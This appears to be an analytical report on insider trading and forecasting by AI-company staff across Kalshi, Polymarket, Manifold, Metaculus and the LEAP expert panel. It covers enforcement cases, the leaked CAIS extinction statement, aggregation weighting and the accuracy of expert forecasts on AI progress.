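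Kalshi's new customers must prove their identity. Outside vendors screen them, and Kalshi refuses accounts to members of Congress and other politicians, according to its *Blocked traders*. Its *Stopping insider trading* lists the groups it screens in advance: people in politics, people in professional sport, and people the law disqualifies, such as certain felons. The list doesn't include AI company staff.

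Since June, Kalshi has asked traders to name their employer before they can enter a high-risk market, and this is its main check on lab employees. Quartz (2026), citing NBC News, reports that Kalshi doesn't plan to check the answers routinely. An OpenAI engineer could enter a previous employer. The question is still useful because employees who didn't know about the ban learn of it, and anyone who lies leaves a false statement on file under their real name.

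Employers can help enforce the rules because they know who works for them. Kalshi has added a tool from Comply that lets firms monitor their employees' trades, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*. An AI company using it could compare trades with its launch calendar, but the tool wouldn't show an employee's secret Polymarket wallet.

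Once trading starts, software looks for odd timing, improbable win rates and accounts that act together. Reporters for ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) saw about a dozen people at work in Kalshi's surveillance office. Robert DeNault, the head of enforcement, told them that his team searches social media and employment records for links between a trader and an event. The team also matches names against lists of paid campaign staff, but there is no comparable public list of everyone at OpenAI.

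Customers can report a suspicious trade from any market's page, and Kalshi's surveillance team monitors these tips around the clock. Kalshi says it freezes flagged accounts immediately, before their owners can withdraw the profits. If it finds a violation, it can take back the gains, impose a fine, and suspend or ban the trader. It reports every confirmed violation to the CFTC.

Kalshi counted over 150 investigations, over 100 potential insider trades blocked, over 20 referrals to law enforcement and five disciplinary actions in the first quarter of 2026. ABC News puts the company's count of investigations for that quarter at more than 200. The ratio of disciplinary actions to investigations, about one in thirty using the figure of 150, isn't a reliable conviction rate, because many of the investigations were probably still open and some of the five actions may have come from older ones.

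Polymarket US has a similar system. It has its own desk for watching trades in real time, and it pays the National Futures Association, the US derivatives industry's self-regulatory body, to look for and investigate violations. Polymarket US can suspend or fine a trader, or refer the case to the authorities.

### What wallets make impossible

Polymarket's international site has had insider-trading rules and surveillance since at least March 2026, although Kalshi's website contrasts Kalshi's own rules with "unregulated platforms" that it says have neither. Polymarket has investigators and software that searches for wallets under common control, but it doesn't know who most of the site's traders are, because they can sign up with an email address or a cryptocurrency wallet. It says it asks its highest-volume traders for more information, but they probably wouldn't include someone who stakes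 a few thousand dollars on one launch.

If OpenAI gave Kalshi a list of its staff, Kalshi could match it against verified customers and block those employees from trading contracts on OpenAI. Polymarket can't stop an employee before the trade because it doesn't have its users' names.

Polymarket also has a harder time punishing traders than Kalshi does. It can restrict a wallet, but the owner can open another. It says it never has custody of users' funds, so it can't hold back winnings as Kalshi can. It also can't easily collect a fine from someone it can't identify. The sanctions it lists are wallet restrictions, legal action and referral to law enforcement.

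Polymarket replies that its international site is "the least anonymous financial market of all time", since anyone can see every wallet's full trading history. If one person opens several wallets, shared funding or similar timing may connect them. The public history helps with tracing a trader afterwards, but someone still has to connect the wallet to a person. Prosecutors say they did this in Spagnuolo's case with records from a payment company.

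A San Francisco engineer who uses the international site to bet on a secret launch date would break both the insider rules and the ban on US traders. Polymarket tries to detect people who get around the ban, but it doesn't publish how many it misses.

### Who has been caught

Some of Kalshi's early cases were easy. In May 2025, online videos seemed to show a candidate for California governor trading on his own candidacy. Kalshi contacted him the same day, and he admitted he knew it was against the rules. According to Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026), he had to give up $246.36 and pay a $2,000 penalty, and Kalshi suspended him for five years. The CFTC said the trades might also have broken federal law.

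A video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast was in a position closer to a lab employee's, because he worked for the company behind the event. He traded about $4,000 on contracts about the channel in August and September 2025. Kalshi's software flagged his nearly perfect record on bets at long odds, and several customers sent in tips. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years, although its website now lists a five-year suspension.

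George Santos, a former congressman, bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while making public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading. Kalshi found that he had intentionally moved the price and had made $17,839.57. It banned him permanently and imposed a $71,356 penalty. An AI executive could do much the same by buying contracts on a launch, hinting that it was close, and then selling them at a higher price.

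The largest penalty went to a White House teleprompter operator who bet on what President Trump would say in speeches. Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches* puts his apparent gains at about $90,000. CBS News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets* (2026) reports that he was later ordered to pay $172,000.

Kalshi has also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. Mark Moran, a candidate who traded on his own race, has sued.

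If a trader is certain to win, a penalty deters the bet only if the chance of paying it exceeds the profit divided by the penalty. That threshold was about 11% for the candidate for governor (246 ÷ 2,246), 25% for Santos, and 52% for the teleprompter operator. The penalties were smallest relative to profit in the cases with the largest profits. A well-paid engineer could also lose their job, which could easily cost more than the fine.

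### Can the exchanges catch a lab employee?

In *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026), Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders. The video editor's case supports this, since both customers and Kalshi's own software spotted his trades. Polymarket also flagged the soldier Gannon Van Dyke's bets on Venezuela and referred them to the authorities before they charged him. The Department of Justice publicly acknowledged the company's help.

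But these people were unusually easy to notice. The candidate for governor appeared in a video, Santos discussed his plans in public, and the editor repeatedly won bets at long odds. Van Dyke allegedly made about $410,000 on an event covered by newspapers around the world. An employee who wins a single $3,000 bet on a launch at 30 cents looks like many other lucky traders. None of these cases involves an AI company, and the dismissal at OpenAI became public through the company and the press, not through an exchange.

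Kalshi does sometimes review small bets. In October 2026 it was reviewing a handful that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). But that review began after a surprising appointment. Investigators have less reason to look at bets on a model launch that everyone expects within weeks, even if one trader knew the exact day.

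The people who have been caught don't show how many insiders went undetected. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that large bets at long odds on Polymarket won 52% of the time in military markets, compared with 14% overall. Skilled analysis may explain some of that gap, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a public ledger deters insiders.

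The exchanges have also had reasons to want informed traders, as the praise from Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, suggests. Polymarket's rules still allow informed trading by people who owe nobody a duty, such as a trader who commissions a private poll. In AI markets, a programmer who writes software to search public cloud logs for the names of unreleased models may bet on what it finds, but an employee who reads the same name on an internal calendar may not.

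## Rules and lab staff on Metaculus and Manifold

Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana, once encouraged the kind of insider trading that Polymarket forbids. Manifold's *Community FAQ*, an early guide to the site, describes insider trading as "not only allowed, but encouraged". In its example, an employee who knows what their company will decide bets on the decision, earning mana and making the price more accurate. The guide adds only that the employee should follow company policy on disclosing internal information. A later Manifold FAQ leaves out the encouragement but doesn't ban insider trading.

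Mana can't be converted to cash, so the employee wins little more than a higher place in Manifold's leagues.

### Judging one's own market

On Manifold, whoever creates a market also decides how it resolves, and may bet on it. An engineer could open a market on whether their employer will launch a model by 31 March, buy "no" shares, delay the launch and then resolve the market to no. Moderators can overturn a resolution, but this one would be correct, since the model would not have launched by the deadline.

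Manifold is also fairly lenient about doubtful resolutions. It tells its moderators to correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong. A creator who gains a lot from a merely ambiguous resolution gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Repeat offenders risk a fine or a ban.

A market whose answer only the creator or close friends can know, such as "Will I eat pizza tonight?", normally doesn't count towards the leagues. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* allows it to count if the creator doesn't trade, gives friends no inside advantage and can provide concrete evidence of the outcome. This rule wouldn't affect the engineer's market, because anyone can see whether a model has launched.

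Manifold lists betting on one's own goals among the site's uses. Someone bets "yes" on finishing a project, and other people bet "no" to motivate them. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a forum post, calls this an officially endorsed form of insider trading. Such a bet gives the person a reason to do the work, but it could also make an engineer reluctant to delay a faulty model, as a bonus for shipping could.

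### The leaked statement of May 2023

The best-documented case of inside information on Manifold concerns a public statement rather than a product. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement*, an account from the Manifold team, describes how the statement leaked when people who knew about it started to bet.

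On 20 May, a user opened a market on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders with no evidence of one soon pushed the price down from 50% to 10%. Then a few accounts began to buy. One trader later wrote that he had seen the text, signatories and release date early, and had told two others on 23 May. All three bet heavily on "yes".

The price should then have risen to nearly 100%, but a few of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheap shares without attracting attention. Some also filled the comments with jokes, which convinced part of the audience that the buying was a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he put the chance of a May release at only 55% because he couldn't tell whether the insiders knew the date. He bet "no" on May and "yes"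 on June and July.

On the morning of the release, the price was 59%. Katja Grace, who writes about AI and had signed the statement, had heard a rumour about what time it would be published and stayed up refreshing the page. She bet as soon as the statement became public and moved the price to 92%. CAIS announced it on Twitter 24 minutes after her first trade.

The insiders' bets improved the forecast. Its squared error is 0.17 at 59%, compared with 0.81 at 10%. According to Manifold, several outsiders also worked out a week or two in advance that a statement was coming. But traders still have an incentive to buy quietly when they are allowed to trade on a secret, and the price never came close to reflecting that several people had been certain of the answer for days.

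CAIS had asked the market's creator to delete it, and the creator passed the request on without naming the organisation. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, later said that an early leak could have left CAIS without a press release ready. One commenter on the account argued that people who suffer leaks share less the next time. An AI company could similarly respond by telling fewer of its staff when a model will launch.

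The account doesn't identify the traders' employers, so it isn't evidence about lab staff in particular. The trader who had seen the text claimed that many AI markets on Manifold are "heavily insider traded", but that is one person's impression.

In the comments on *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement*, another posting of the same account, someone with moderator powers recalls a request from an employee of an unnamed big technology company who had opened a market on the company. The employee's boss had told them to get rid of it. The moderator hid the market from the site's listings and told the employee to cancel it, so the employer's objection had more effect here than any Manifold rule.

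### What Metaculus forbids

Metaculus bars employees of Metaculus and its "Partners" from its prize competitions, along with their immediate families and anyone in the same household. A partner is a sponsor or another organisation that helped to arrange the competition or is involved in it. Eligibility doesn't depend on what entrants know, and the rules don't mention employees of the companies that the questions are about, so an OpenAI engineer may enter a contest that asks when OpenAI will release its next model, unless OpenAI is a partner.

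Metaculus's FAQ and community guidelines don't fill this gap. Under the FAQ, nobody should write a question that rewards illegal or harmful ways of changing the outcome. This rule applies to questions rather than forecasters, and it allows questions about launch dates because delaying a launch is usually neither illegal nor harmful. In the community guidelines, Metaculus asks users to mention conflicts of interest when they argue about how a question should resolve. The example given is a user who stands to win points, though a lab employee could reasonably apply the same advice to their job.

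Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus, whereas Manifold lets forecasters resolve their own. For some especially important questions, Metaculus hands the decision to a named person or group, called a Resolution Council. The Metaculus FAQ has no rule about where council members may work.

If Google sponsored a contest on AI launches, the standard rules would bar Google's staff and even a Google accountant's flatmate, but an OpenAI release engineer could still forecast OpenAI's own launch. The rule is a sensible way to stop a sponsor's staff from winning its prizes, but it does little to prevent the use of inside information.

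Even that protection is only a default that a contest's own rules can override. For a contest sponsored by RAND, Metaculus (2025) wrote separate rules that let anyone participate but limit prizes to undergraduates. The standard rules apply only to what the separate rules don't cover. An AI company could presumably arrange similar terms that let its staff take part.

A sponsor may also want to hire the winners. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) let the investment firm Bridgewater see entrants' names, email addresses and results, so that it can approach the best about jobs. If an AI company recruited from a tournament this way, some entrants would be forecasting the launches of a company they hoped to work for. Their scores would still depend on accuracy, so they would have little reason to skew their forecasts in the company's favor.

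The prizes are small. The Bridgewater contest splits $25,000 among up to 100 people, an average of $250 each if all the prizes are awarded. By comparison, the accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made over $3,000 each from a single launch.

#### Why an insider might forecast early and say nothing

Metaculus rewards inside information differently from a market, using a Peer score that compares forecasters with each other. If the event happens, a forecaster's score is 100 times the average difference between the logarithm of their probability and the logarithms of the others' probabilities. If an employee knows that a launch will happen and says 99% from the day the question opens, while everyone else stays at 50%, the employee earns 100 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.50), or about 68 points.

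Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open, so an employee who waits until the last tenth of that time earns only about 7 points. Insiders therefore do best on Metaculus by forecasting as soon as they know the outcome, whereas in a market they can still buy cheap shares on the last day.

Lab employees have no reason to explain their forecasts, though. If the employee posts the launch date in the comments and everybody moves to 99%, the employee loses the advantage and earns nothing more. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which examines Metaculus and Good Judgment Open among others, warns that competitions sometimes give people reasons not to reveal their best forecasts. Here the employee does reveal the forecast, but as one number among many, without the reason that would persuade anyone else.

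#### The argument that insiders will go elsewhere

Another forecasting platform, almanis, covers geopolitics, economics and listed shares. Its answer to insider trading is that people with inside information have "much more profitable forums than ours" in which to use it.

An employee who wants money would probably use a secret launch date on Polymarket, where it is worth far more than on a site that awards points. An employee who would never risk prosecution but enjoys being near the top of a leaderboard might still use it on Metaculus or Manifold, and may not even see a forecast for points as misuse of a secret.

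### Who the forecasters are

The public pages of Metaculus and Manifold don't show how many forecasters work at AI companies. In its terms for the Bridgewater contest, Metaculus requires accurate registration details but says it can't guarantee any user's identity. Winners have to prove who they are and may have to fill in tax forms, so Metaculus learns their names but not necessarily their employers. These checks don't cover the many forecasters who never win a prize.

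Manifold shows every account's bets, but this helps identify lab staff only if the account's owner says where they work. People in the field may know more. The trader who had seen the CAIS statement wrote that some of the "yes" bettors were obviously from the AI world "if you know who people are". An outsider who tried to identify them from their bets would risk the same false alarms as with Polymarket wallets.

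Employees can also reveal information by not forecasting. If an employee who forecasts every launch skips one, attentive users may guess why. To protect a secret, an employee would have to stay out of all questions about the company, including those on which they have no inside information.

One person may also forecast from several accounts. Metaculus forbids this and Manifold tries to prevent it, but *Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports that several of Manifold's highest earners had made their gains using extra accounts. Ten identical forecasts could therefore come from a single employee rather than ten.

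### Ten employees among a hundred forecasters

Suppose 100 people forecast whether a company will release a model by 31 March. Ninety are outsiders, whose forecasts are spread evenly from 10% to 70%. The other ten are lab staff, who all say 90%. Without the staff, the mean and the median are both 40%. With them, the mean is 45%:

(90 × 40 + 10 × 90) ÷ 100 = 45.

The median rises only to about 43%. It lies halfway between the 50th and 51st lowest forecasts, and both of those still come from outsiders.

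This calculation weights everyone's forecast equally, but Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, leaving out bots by default, then numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. Among 100 forecasts, the ten newest have about 43% of the total weight. If those ten are the staff forecasts, and the outsiders' forecasts are in no particular order, the published figure rises to about 63%. If the staff forecasts are the ten oldest, they have almost no weight and the figure stays at 40%.

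As a rough rule, about √N recent forecasters can substantially change the published figure on a question with N forecasters. The Metaculus question on the first general AI system has about 1,900 forecasters, so around 44 would be enough if all the forecasts still counted. Fewer may be needed, because Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it or changes the default setting. A few dozen lab employees who update after the same internal demonstration could therefore move a forecast that appears to come from nearly two thousand people.

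#### Information or bias

Whether the shift helps depends on the true chance. The table shows the squared error in the published probability, which is the part of the expected Brier score that a better forecast could remove.

| True chance of release | Outsiders only (40%) | Staff with equal weight (43%) | Staff as the ten newest (63%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.217 | 0.073 |
| 40% | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
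| 20% | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.185 |

In the first row, the staff have seen the launch calendar and are right. Ten people have the correct probability, but with equal weights the published figure is still 43%, so most of what they know is lost. Recency weights preserve much more of it.

In the other two rows, the staff are merely optimistic. Equal weights prevent almost all the damage if the outsiders were right. The damage is larger in the last row because the outsiders were already too optimistic, and the staff push the figure further in the wrong direction. Outsiders could easily be too optimistic if they based their views on the company's own announcements.

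Suppose the staff either know that an event has a 90% chance of happening or are optimistic about one that has a 40% chance. If all forecasters are weighted equally, including the staff reduces the average error as long as there is at least a 3% chance that they know. If the true chance in the optimistic case is 20% instead of 40%, that threshold rises to 31%. When the staff are the ten newest forecasters, the two thresholds are 23% and 45%.

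Lab staff probably meet these thresholds on a launch a few weeks away, but they may not on a question about AGI in 2030. No schedule exists for that, and people who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to join a lab. Agreement among staff is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ten colleagues who have read the same schedule or heard the same speech by the chief executive are likely to be right or wrong together.

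Access to secrets doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Metaculus' FAQ cites work by the political scientist Philip Tetlock in which the combined forecasts of outsiders beat those of intelligence analysts who could read classified material. His finding applies more to questions about the general direction of AI than to questions about launch dates, because a launch calendar often contains the answer, which a classified report on a foreign government seldom does.

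### How accurate Metaculus has been on AI

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. Their average log score was 0.701, on a scale where higher is better and a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The average for all resolved questions with numerical answers on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

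Forecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' valuations, though the error was small enough that it could have been chance. Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence that forecasters leaned towards fast or slow progress.

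This pattern suggests that a lab researcher who had seen an unreleased model's test results could have corrected some of the benchmark forecasts. The same researcher's enthusiasm might have worsened the forecasts on research papers or company valuations.

Prieto found no link between the number of forecasters on a question, which ranged from 25 to 100, and the score. He suggests that the benefit of a larger crowd may run out before 25. If so, a lab employee's forecast would help because of what the employee knows, rather than because it makes the crowd larger.

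These results are weaker evidence about today's forecasts, because most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prieto also scored a more complicated combined forecast, which gave some users more weight than others and which Metaculus stopped using in November 2024. The change of method probably matters less than the age of the questions, since on questions that resolved in 2021, the combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.107 and the weighted median that Metaculus publishes now had a score of 0.108.

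Prieto also compares the tournament with an earlier, separate round of AI questions, which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered together. Their average score on questions with numerical answers was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701. This doesn't show that the experts helped, because only 11 such questions had resolved, those questions may have been easier, and the top forecasters might have done equally well alone.

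Neither comparison separates forecasters by employer, so it isn't possible to say whether lab staff made Metaculus' AI forecasts better or worse. Metaculus could compare lab staff with other forecasters directly if it asked about employers, at least for the staff who answered truthfully. It could use a form like the one for the RAND contest, which students fill in if they want a prize. RAND receives the answers without names but linked to each participant's score.

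## Expert panels that include AI company employees

The Forecasting Research Institute asks everyone who joins LEAP, its monthly expert panel, where they work, whereas Metaculus doesn't ask its users. At launch in 2025, 76 of the 339 experts worked in the AI industry. The others were 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. For comparison, the institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

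### Who joins the panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. For the industry group, they looked for people who had contributed to leading models or who worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. Invited experts could also recommend anyone who fit one of the panel's categories or had enough academic citations, so an engineer at a lab could recommend a colleague.

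Of the 76 industry professionals, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work at other prominent AI companies or helped to build a leading model. The remaining 35 joined the panel through other routes, such as recommendations or academic publications. The views that the institute reports as "industry" therefore come mostly from people outside the five companies.

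Lab staff were also roughly 40% as likely as other invited experts to answer the first survey. Murphy and colleagues found that people at the ten labs behind the most computationally intensive models made up 18% of the original invitation list but only 8% of respondents. Nobody knows what the staff who didn't answer would have said. They may have been busier or more worried about revealing secrets, and those who knew the most secrets may have been the least likely to reply.

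To compensate, Murphy and colleagues give extra weight to the lab staff who did answer, which raises their share of the total to 16%. This correction works only if the lab staff who answered have similar views to those who didn't. It also roughly doubles the influence of lab staff on the published forecasts. If all of them gave higher answers than every other expert, the median would fall at the 54th percentile of the other experts' answers without the weighting and at the 60th with it. The weighting did not change the main results.

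### Pay, anonymity and conflicts of interest

LEAP pays experts twice as much as it pays superforecasters. The median expert spends at least 44 minutes on a survey, so the fee of about $167 works out to at most $227 an hour. Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations, which human and AI judges choose. The institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them.

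The institute publishes extracts from these explanations without names, crediting them to "one expert" or "another". An employee can therefore disagree with their chief executive anonymously, and nobody gains publicity from a bold forecast. But readers can't tell whether a confident remark about how fast models are improving came from someone who trains them or from an economist.

Experts report their main employer when they enrol, and the institute uses this to group them. Murphy and colleagues' account of recruitment mentions no question about shares, stock options or consulting work, and the published results don't separate panelists by financial interest. A professor who advises Anthropic for a fee could count as a computer scientist, and an engineer who left Google for a think tank could count as a policy expert while still owning many Google shares.

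### What industry professionals forecast

In LEAP's first three surveys, industry professionals gave much the same forecasts as other experts. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress, and compared the four expert groups in pairs. The groups differed significantly in 32 of the 408 comparisons. About 20 would differ by chance if all four groups held identical views. Many of the 68 forecasts concern the same quantity in different years, so one chance difference can show up several times. The excess over 20 therefore isn't strong evidence of real disagreement. Half of the comparisons involve industry professionals, but the total of 32 doesn't show which groups differed.

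Comparisons of this size can easily miss a moderate difference. For example, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the middle half of experts answered between 9% and 30%. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a comparison of 76 industry professionals with 68 economists has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least 7 percentage points. When the 20 people at the five leading companies are compared with all the other experts, the gap would have to be about 10 points. Even if lab staff expected AI to assist a quarter of all work hours, that comparison might well not detect the difference.

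The clearer difference in 2025 was between experts as a whole and superforecasters. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts, but experts expected faster progress on 26% and slower progress on 4%. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%.

By Wave 8, the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters had largely caught up with experts and expected faster progress on some questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their median year for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Average ratings of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale with a maximum of 10, also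 rose among people who had answered the same question in 2025, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The summary of Wave 8 gives no separate figures for AI company staff.

#### Growth forecasts from 27 employees

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They chose research and engineering staff at random from companies that build leading models and from highly funded start-ups. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours. The advertised prizes were for the best explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts. This is understandable because half the questions are about 2050,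 but it gives employees less reason to set aside wishful thinking.

The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in US GDP. Each five-year period leads up to a forecast date, 2030 or 2050.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
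| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. AI experts and economists mostly agree on how likely that is. The middle half of AI experts put the chance between 5% and 20%, and the middle half of economists put it between 7% and 20%. They disagree about the economic growth that would follow. An economy growing 5.3% a year expands by 29% in five years, compared with 19% at 3.5% a year.

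Secret knowledge of unreleased models can't easily explain this gap, because all the forecasters were told to assume the same AI capabilities. Staff may know more than economists about how quickly customers adopt AI, but that knowledge is of limited use in a forecast for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues combine industry and policy professionals in most of their results, so the higher growth forecasts could come mainly from people at think tanks rather than company staff.

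### What company leaders predict in public

Leaders of AI companies have publicly predicted much faster progress than the typical panelist expects. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In the same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested AGI was five to ten years away. The median LEAP expert gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

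Some of this gap may reflect different definitions of AGI rather than real disagreement, because LEAP's definition is strict about both performance and cost. Altman could be right about AGI as he defines it while LEAP's panelists continue to vote no.

Forecasts about jobs are a little easier to compare. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar jobs to grow 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, which is less than the 6.8% that recent trends would imply but far from mass unemployment.

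Another of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons is less reliable. They contrast the leaders' claims with an average expert forecast of 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but LEAP had asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 23%. Readers raised this problem in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised both the announcement and its report.

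As a group, LEAP's 76 industry professionals don't seem to share the leaders' timetable. If most of them expected such fast change, their forecasts would have differed clearly from the economists'. The 20 who work at the five leading companies might still agree with their chief executives, since they are only about a quarter of the industry group and could hold extreme views without moving its median very far.

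Company leaders also have a public audience, which panelists don't, and they lose no pay when their forecasts are wrong. In a blog post about LEAP, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in The Economist that companies may make some of their grander claims with marketing in mind. An anonymous panelist who can win a prize for accuracy has much less reason to exaggerate.

### How accurate the experts have been

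The best evidence on accuracy comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade one another. Results for 38 of its 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

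| Result that occurred | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, though they still thought all four unlikely. However, the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue.

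Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology as well as AI, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. This pattern looks more like enthusiasm for one's own field than better information, although a few questions can't settle the matter.

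#### Fifteen hard problems

In Wave 4 of LEAP, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts underestimated how well AI would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast that the best score by any model would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

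A reader of that report objected that the test had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 later solved five, but only two of those were new. The reader argued that AI's overall ability had therefore improved less than the jump in the best single score suggests.

Luck also matters more with so few problems. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems solved, but a model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Forecasters were predicting the best score by any model, which makes a lucky result more likely to count. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is nearly 40%. The objection weakens the case that experts badly misjudged AI progress, but the forecast for 2026 was still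 too low, and the 2030 forecast allowed for no improvement over GPT-5.2's score.

#### A survey of people who expect AI soon

In another survey, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts on five benchmarks with the results. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse than the others, though the difference could be chance. An employee's belief that powerful AI is close therefore gives little reason to trust their forecast for the next year.

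Inside knowledge could also have reduced some of the survey's errors. The median forecast for the top score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. An employee who knew what their company intended to publish could have corrected that assumption.

Forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it came to $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used old data for OpenAI; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A company's finance staff might have known that the starting figure was too low. But even from $6.4 billion, revenue that tripled in a year would have reached only about $19 billion, so most of the error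 came from growth that finance staff might not have foreseen either.

### No scores by employer

None of these results shows how accurate company staff were. The experts in the 2022 tournament were specialists in a field, not necessarily employees of AI companies, and Epoch AI doesn't divide its 421 forecasters by employer. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it planned to assess the accuracy of expert subgroups as questions resolved, several of which were due to resolve by the end of 2025. It doesn't appear to have published scores by employer since. Its summaries of Waves 9 and 10, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, give forecasts only for experts, superforecasters and the public.

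Every claim about the reliability of lab staff on these panels is therefore partly a guess. If all 20 people at the five leading companies had correctly forecast 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, the median of more than 300 experts would hardly have changed. The institute would have reported that experts underestimated progress whether those 20 were right or as wrong as everyone else.

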